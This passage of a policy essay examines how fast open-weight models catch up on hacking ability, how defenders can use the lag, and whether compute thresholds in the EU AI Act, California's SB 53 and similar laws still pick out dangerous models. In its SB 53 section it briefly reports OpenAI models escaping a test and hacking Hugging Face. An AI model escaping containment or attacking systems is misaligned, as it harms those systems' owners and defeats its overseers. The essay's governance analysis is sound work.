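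Some defenders used the time well. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, which found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Mozilla, an early user, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's improved techniques for using them, so another organisation with the same access might achieve less.

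Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until users install the fix. The PHP bugs sat unfixed for two years after researchers first found them. Each published fix can also help attackers, as Epoch's Firefox tests showed, so a burst of fixes creates some danger. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, but GLM-5.3 produced an exploit in less than two days. Browsers can update themselves, but a hospital with old equipment may take longer than the whole lag to install a fix.

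The next capability to prepare for already exists. In December 2026, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that these two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated network in every completed run, although that network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. With a lag of 4 to 7 months from that report, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between April and July 2027, or earlier if the lag is counted from the models' release. AISI warns, however, that its measured lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the largest recent jumps.

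### What to do about dangerous weights

SaferAI's Henry Papadatos told reporters that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". The best reason for this view is that a developer who misjudges a model cannot take it back after releasing it.

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, replies that such a restriction cannot last. A policy can try to keep track of the most advanced models, because they need enormous computing clusters. But keeping one fixed capability away from terrorists gets harder over time, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling and the authorities would have to watch more and more people with smaller and smaller computers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons, though very costly, were somewhat enforceable because a bomb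 needs enriched uranium, and that AI has no comparable physical bottleneck.

These are objections to a permanent ban, and Toner supports short delays. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Two weeks is short compared with the lag of 4 to 7 months, and a longer delay would require every developer close to the frontier to agree. When The Next Web described the US government's voluntary reviews, they reportedly did not cover open models.

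A developer can also remove hazardous material from the training data. This may work better for specialised knowledge than for hacking, which draws on the general programming skill that developers want their models to have. But anyone with the weights can train the model further on the missing material.

Toner would rather treat the delay as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when everyone knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. In computer security this could mean helping operators of power grids and other essential services change their practices, and planning how to recover from a major attack. In biology Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing broad-spectrum antivirals and vaccines. Screening looks especially useful because it limits access to materials, which remain hard to get even when the model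 is free. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier proposed adaptation as a complement to controls on AI itself, arguing that those controls become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

Toner admits that the buffer may be too short, especially if several threats arrive at once or a new technique suddenly makes models that are already public much better at hacking. A lag of 4 to 7 months makes that worry serious, because it is enough time to fix a browser but probably not to develop a vaccine or replace a hospital's computer systems. Work on those has to begin before any model has the capability, based on a forecast.

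Cheap open models can speed up some of this work. Z.ai argued in a Reuters report by Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced tools instead of depending on a few closed providers. The security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.3 was about as accurate as Opus 4.8 at finding flaws in code, and cost 15 cents per genuine flaw against $1.04 (*GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*). At that price, a volunteer project could check its code regularly. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during a breach, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more.

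Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both views may be right, but about different defenders. Large software makers can find flaws cheaply and fix them quickly through automatic updates, while organisations that install fixes late benefit little and face attackers with the same cheap tools. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

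## How to test whether a compute threshold still works

Patches and vaccines help against a model that already exists. Several laws are meant to work earlier, by placing duties on the companies that train the most advanced models. They identify those models with a compute threshold, which is the number of training operations above which the duties apply.

### What the laws count

Under Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and the number of users, and can change the threshold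 as algorithms and hardware improve.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Of the developers above it, only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. In October 2026 a federal bill drafted by Anthropic began circulating in Congress. It would classify models above 10²⁵ FLOP as frontier systems, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

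A cut in inference prices moves no model across any of these lines. Better algorithms often lower prices and training requirements together, but the two can also move in opposite directions. Training compute is roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

For any amount of training compute, there is a model size that gives the best performance. A smaller model needs so much more training text to match it that total training compute rises, but developers accept this because the smaller model is cheaper to run. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models have been shrinking relative to the best size by about 42% a year. Some of the fall in inference prices has therefore come from extra training, which brings a model's training compute closer to the threshold.

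### How fast a threshold erodes

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a capability by a factor *g* each year, it falls tenfold in

*t* = ln 10 / ln *g* years.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates of *g* from 3x to 60x a year. The low end, a halving about every eight months, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The high end comes from Aaron Scher's 2025 analysis of how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. The table includes 6x as a middle value. Its last column applies each rate to a capability that took 10²⁵ FLOP when GPT-4 came out, three and three-quarter years ago.

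| Yearly fall | Time to fall tenfold | Compute needed now |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 60x | 7 months | 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP |

The last figure can't be right, because it is about a fiftieth of the compute used to train AlphaFold, which is too little to train a model like GPT-4. A rate of 60x can at most describe the period just after a capability appears, when prices also fall fastest. A follower may also have trained on a stronger model's outputs, in which case its total leaves out compute it benefited from.

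Another reason not to apply a fast rate of improvement to smaller training runs is that many improvements help a great deal in large runs but little or not at all in small ones. Davidson (2026) explains this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* A saving that a leading developer measures at 10²⁵ FLOP may not be available to someone working with a thousandth of that.

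Even so, the threshold has already eroded considerably. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from August 2025, scores far above the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond. It took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Ruiloba Portilla uses. That is about an eighteenth of the EU's threshold, so a model can now have the capabilities of GPT-4, the first model to cross the threshold, and still fall below it.

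How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to supervise the most advanced models of the day, it does no harm that GPT-4's abilities are now available below the threshold. But a threshold meant to monitor one particular dangerous ability has to fall as fast as the compute needed for that ability.

### How many models it covers

A threshold can also cover more models as budgets grow and chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶.

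Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, from 12 developers. About two new ones appeared each month during 2024. If that pace continued, the total would reach about 114 by the end of 2028, just above the low end of the forecast range. Reaching the high end would require more than six new models a month. The count is a year and a half old, so it can't show which pace is closer to the current one.

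The number of developers may matter more to a regulator than the number of models. A regulator overseeing three hundred models would have to deal with fifteen safety teams if the models came from fifteen companies, but a hundred teams if they came from a hundred companies. With only fifteen companies, many of the models would also be variants of each other.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would keep the workload manageable. But the threshold would rise with the largest run even as a dangerous capability became easier to train.

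### Making up for training with inference

Inference scaling means getting better answers from a trained model by letting it use more compute per task. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that this could undermine compute thresholds in two ways. Users could run a model long enough that it performs like one with far more training. Or a developer could have a model work at length on many problems, train a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeat.

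Ruiloba Portilla tested the first idea on public results from four benchmarks, grouping models by training compute and by the number of tokens they used. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla writes that making up for one order of magnitude less training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, a factor of 25, but the token counts in the essay give a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude. Both values fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's earlier estimate of one to two orders of magnitude.

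Operations are a better unit than tokens here, because a smaller model uses less computing per token. If the best model size grows with the square root of training compute, as the standard scaling laws suggest, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would be about a third as large. The extra inference would then take only four or five times as many operations. Real models depart from the best size, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests that making up for less training with more inference takes less computing than the token counts imply.

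Falling inference prices weaken a compute threshold here, even though they don't change any model's training compute. If prices fall by a factor of 13 each year, a user who needs 14 times as many tokens with a smaller model would pay in about a year what the user of the larger model pays today. If prices fall by a factor of 5 each year, it would take about 20 months.

Scores stopped improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training did better at every token budget. So the results don't support the fear that extra tokens could make a 10²⁴ FLOP model perform like a 10²⁷ FLOP one. The benefit of extra tokens also varies by task. The larger version of gpt-oss-20b, with nine times the training compute, gained about five times as much from each increase in tokens on a test of scientific coding, but the smaller model gained more on a test of using software tools to help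 customers. Larger models tended to have the advantage on harder tests, and most dangerous tasks are presumably hard.

The data are limited, and the training compute for most closed models is an estimate. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated sampling, where a model makes many attempts and the user keeps the best. That omission matters especially for hacking, because an attacker can easily tell whether an exploit works.

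Ord's worry about training a model on its own long chains of reasoning is harder to dismiss. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe from outside whether developers are doing this, but the conditions for it are in place, since models are getting smaller and cheaper to run. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data towards a model's total. California's SB 53 lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) and other material changes, but does not mention synthetic data. A developer in California could therefore do much of the computing for this kind of training without clearly adding to the model's total.

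### Leading models below the threshold

The most direct evidence against the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold is a disclosure by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish on December 4, 2026. He said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Some had used considerably less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's compute, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

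McCandlish did not name the models. In that discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are probably below the threshold and that Fable and Mythos are above it. If so, Opus 4.6, which AISI used as a standard for hacking ability, was not a frontier model under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer, and would have to publish a safety framework, as long as it had trained one model above the threshold. But the duties SB 53 attaches to each frontier model, such as publishing a report when it is released, would not apply to Opus 4.6.

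The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of these models, but McCandlish gave no lower bound, so it may not cover all of them. The disclosure also casts doubt on counts of models above either threshold, since those counts rely on outside estimates.

An incident has already tested SB 53. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The law did not cover the attack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho 2026). McCandlish blames the compute threshold. That may be right, but Anthropic has no access to OpenAI's training figures, and the law also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury,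 so a lower threshold alone might not have brought the hack within the law.

### Keeping the threshold as a filter

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. Small recent models often outperform much larger older ones, and nobody can reliably predict which abilities will appear at which scale. The Claude figures support her argument.

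*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy. It proposes using compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer inspection, and basing safety measures on what the inspection finds. Compute suits this role because outsiders can check it and developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas a model can't be tested until it exists.

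Treating a compute threshold as a first filter is a good defence against the charge that it catches harmless models, because inspection can clear them. The defence is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody inspects those. A first filter should therefore be set low, with a way to add models it misses. The EU's AI Act meets both conditions better than California's SB 53 does, because its threshold is lower and the Commission can designate models below it.

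Anthropic has recommended a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for large developers since June, and McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10²⁵ is about one hundredth of the 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. He argues in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* that smaller companies would have to bear costs that the largest ones can easily absorb.

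The complaint about distance from the frontier is much weaker since Anthropic's disclosure. If models that advanced the frontier used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, a 10²⁵ threshold is within a factor of ten of them. The complaint about cost is stronger in the long run because, judging by the model forecasts, more companies will be able to afford such a training run each year. A revenue test addresses this by exempting small companies from the expensive duties, but a small company could then release a dangerous open-weight model without having to meet them.

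### Lowering it further

A government that wants to prevent a capability, rather than just receive reports about it, needs a threshold that falls as algorithms improve. Barnett considers a ban based on an international agreement proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²². Toner's objection applies here too, because lowering those limits over time would require monitoring ever smaller computers.

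An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 29,000 chips, a run of 10²⁵ takes about 2,900, and a run of 10²⁴ takes about 290. The authorities can find a building with 29,000 chips far more easily than a room with 290.

Barnett would therefore also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments could track the relatively few people able to advance the frontier and interview them about their work. But researchers could move to countries that don't cooperate, and the method would largely fail once AI systems did the research. These heavy measures make sense only for governments that want strong assurance that nobody is training a dangerous model, and a reporting law like SB 53 doesn't need them.

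On the forum, backslashN took Anthropic's disclosure as very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because an unmonitored group might need less compute than people had thought. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. By Nesov's guesses, matching Fable 5 would take about 10²⁶ FLOP even with the newest methods, and that much compute would be hard to hide.

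Governments could also monitor inference, which would address the substitution Ord describes. Developers of closed services could do much of the monitoring themselves, but downloadable models would be much harder to cover. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. Governments would therefore have to watch every small cluster.

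### Measuring capability

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Developers would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have also called for agreed limits on capability.

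Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, known as loss. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open maths problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If the logarithm is the natural one, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 2.7 equally likely next tokens and choosing among 2.1.

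Loss has one clear advantage over compute. When a better algorithm lets a developer train an equally good model with fewer operations, the compute total falls but the loss stays the same. For this reason, a commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls loss "directionally much better than just compute".

But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to the proposal, that loss leaves out whatever happens after the first stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. A limit on loss alone would encourage developers to do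 more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a limit of 0.76 would mean something different at each.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a cap on perplexity would still allow. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading closed models behave the same way, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts the result would carry over neatly, especially if a cap pushed all the effort into later training.

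Kaplan would combine measures of the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and AI's share of the work on new models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies. California's November proposals are similar. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

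Testing of this kind would catch an efficient model that a compute threshold misses. It would also cost much more than counting operations, and somebody would have to decide which of the thousands of existing models to test. Regulators could use a low compute threshold to make the first selection, provided that they could add a model below it when test results justified it.
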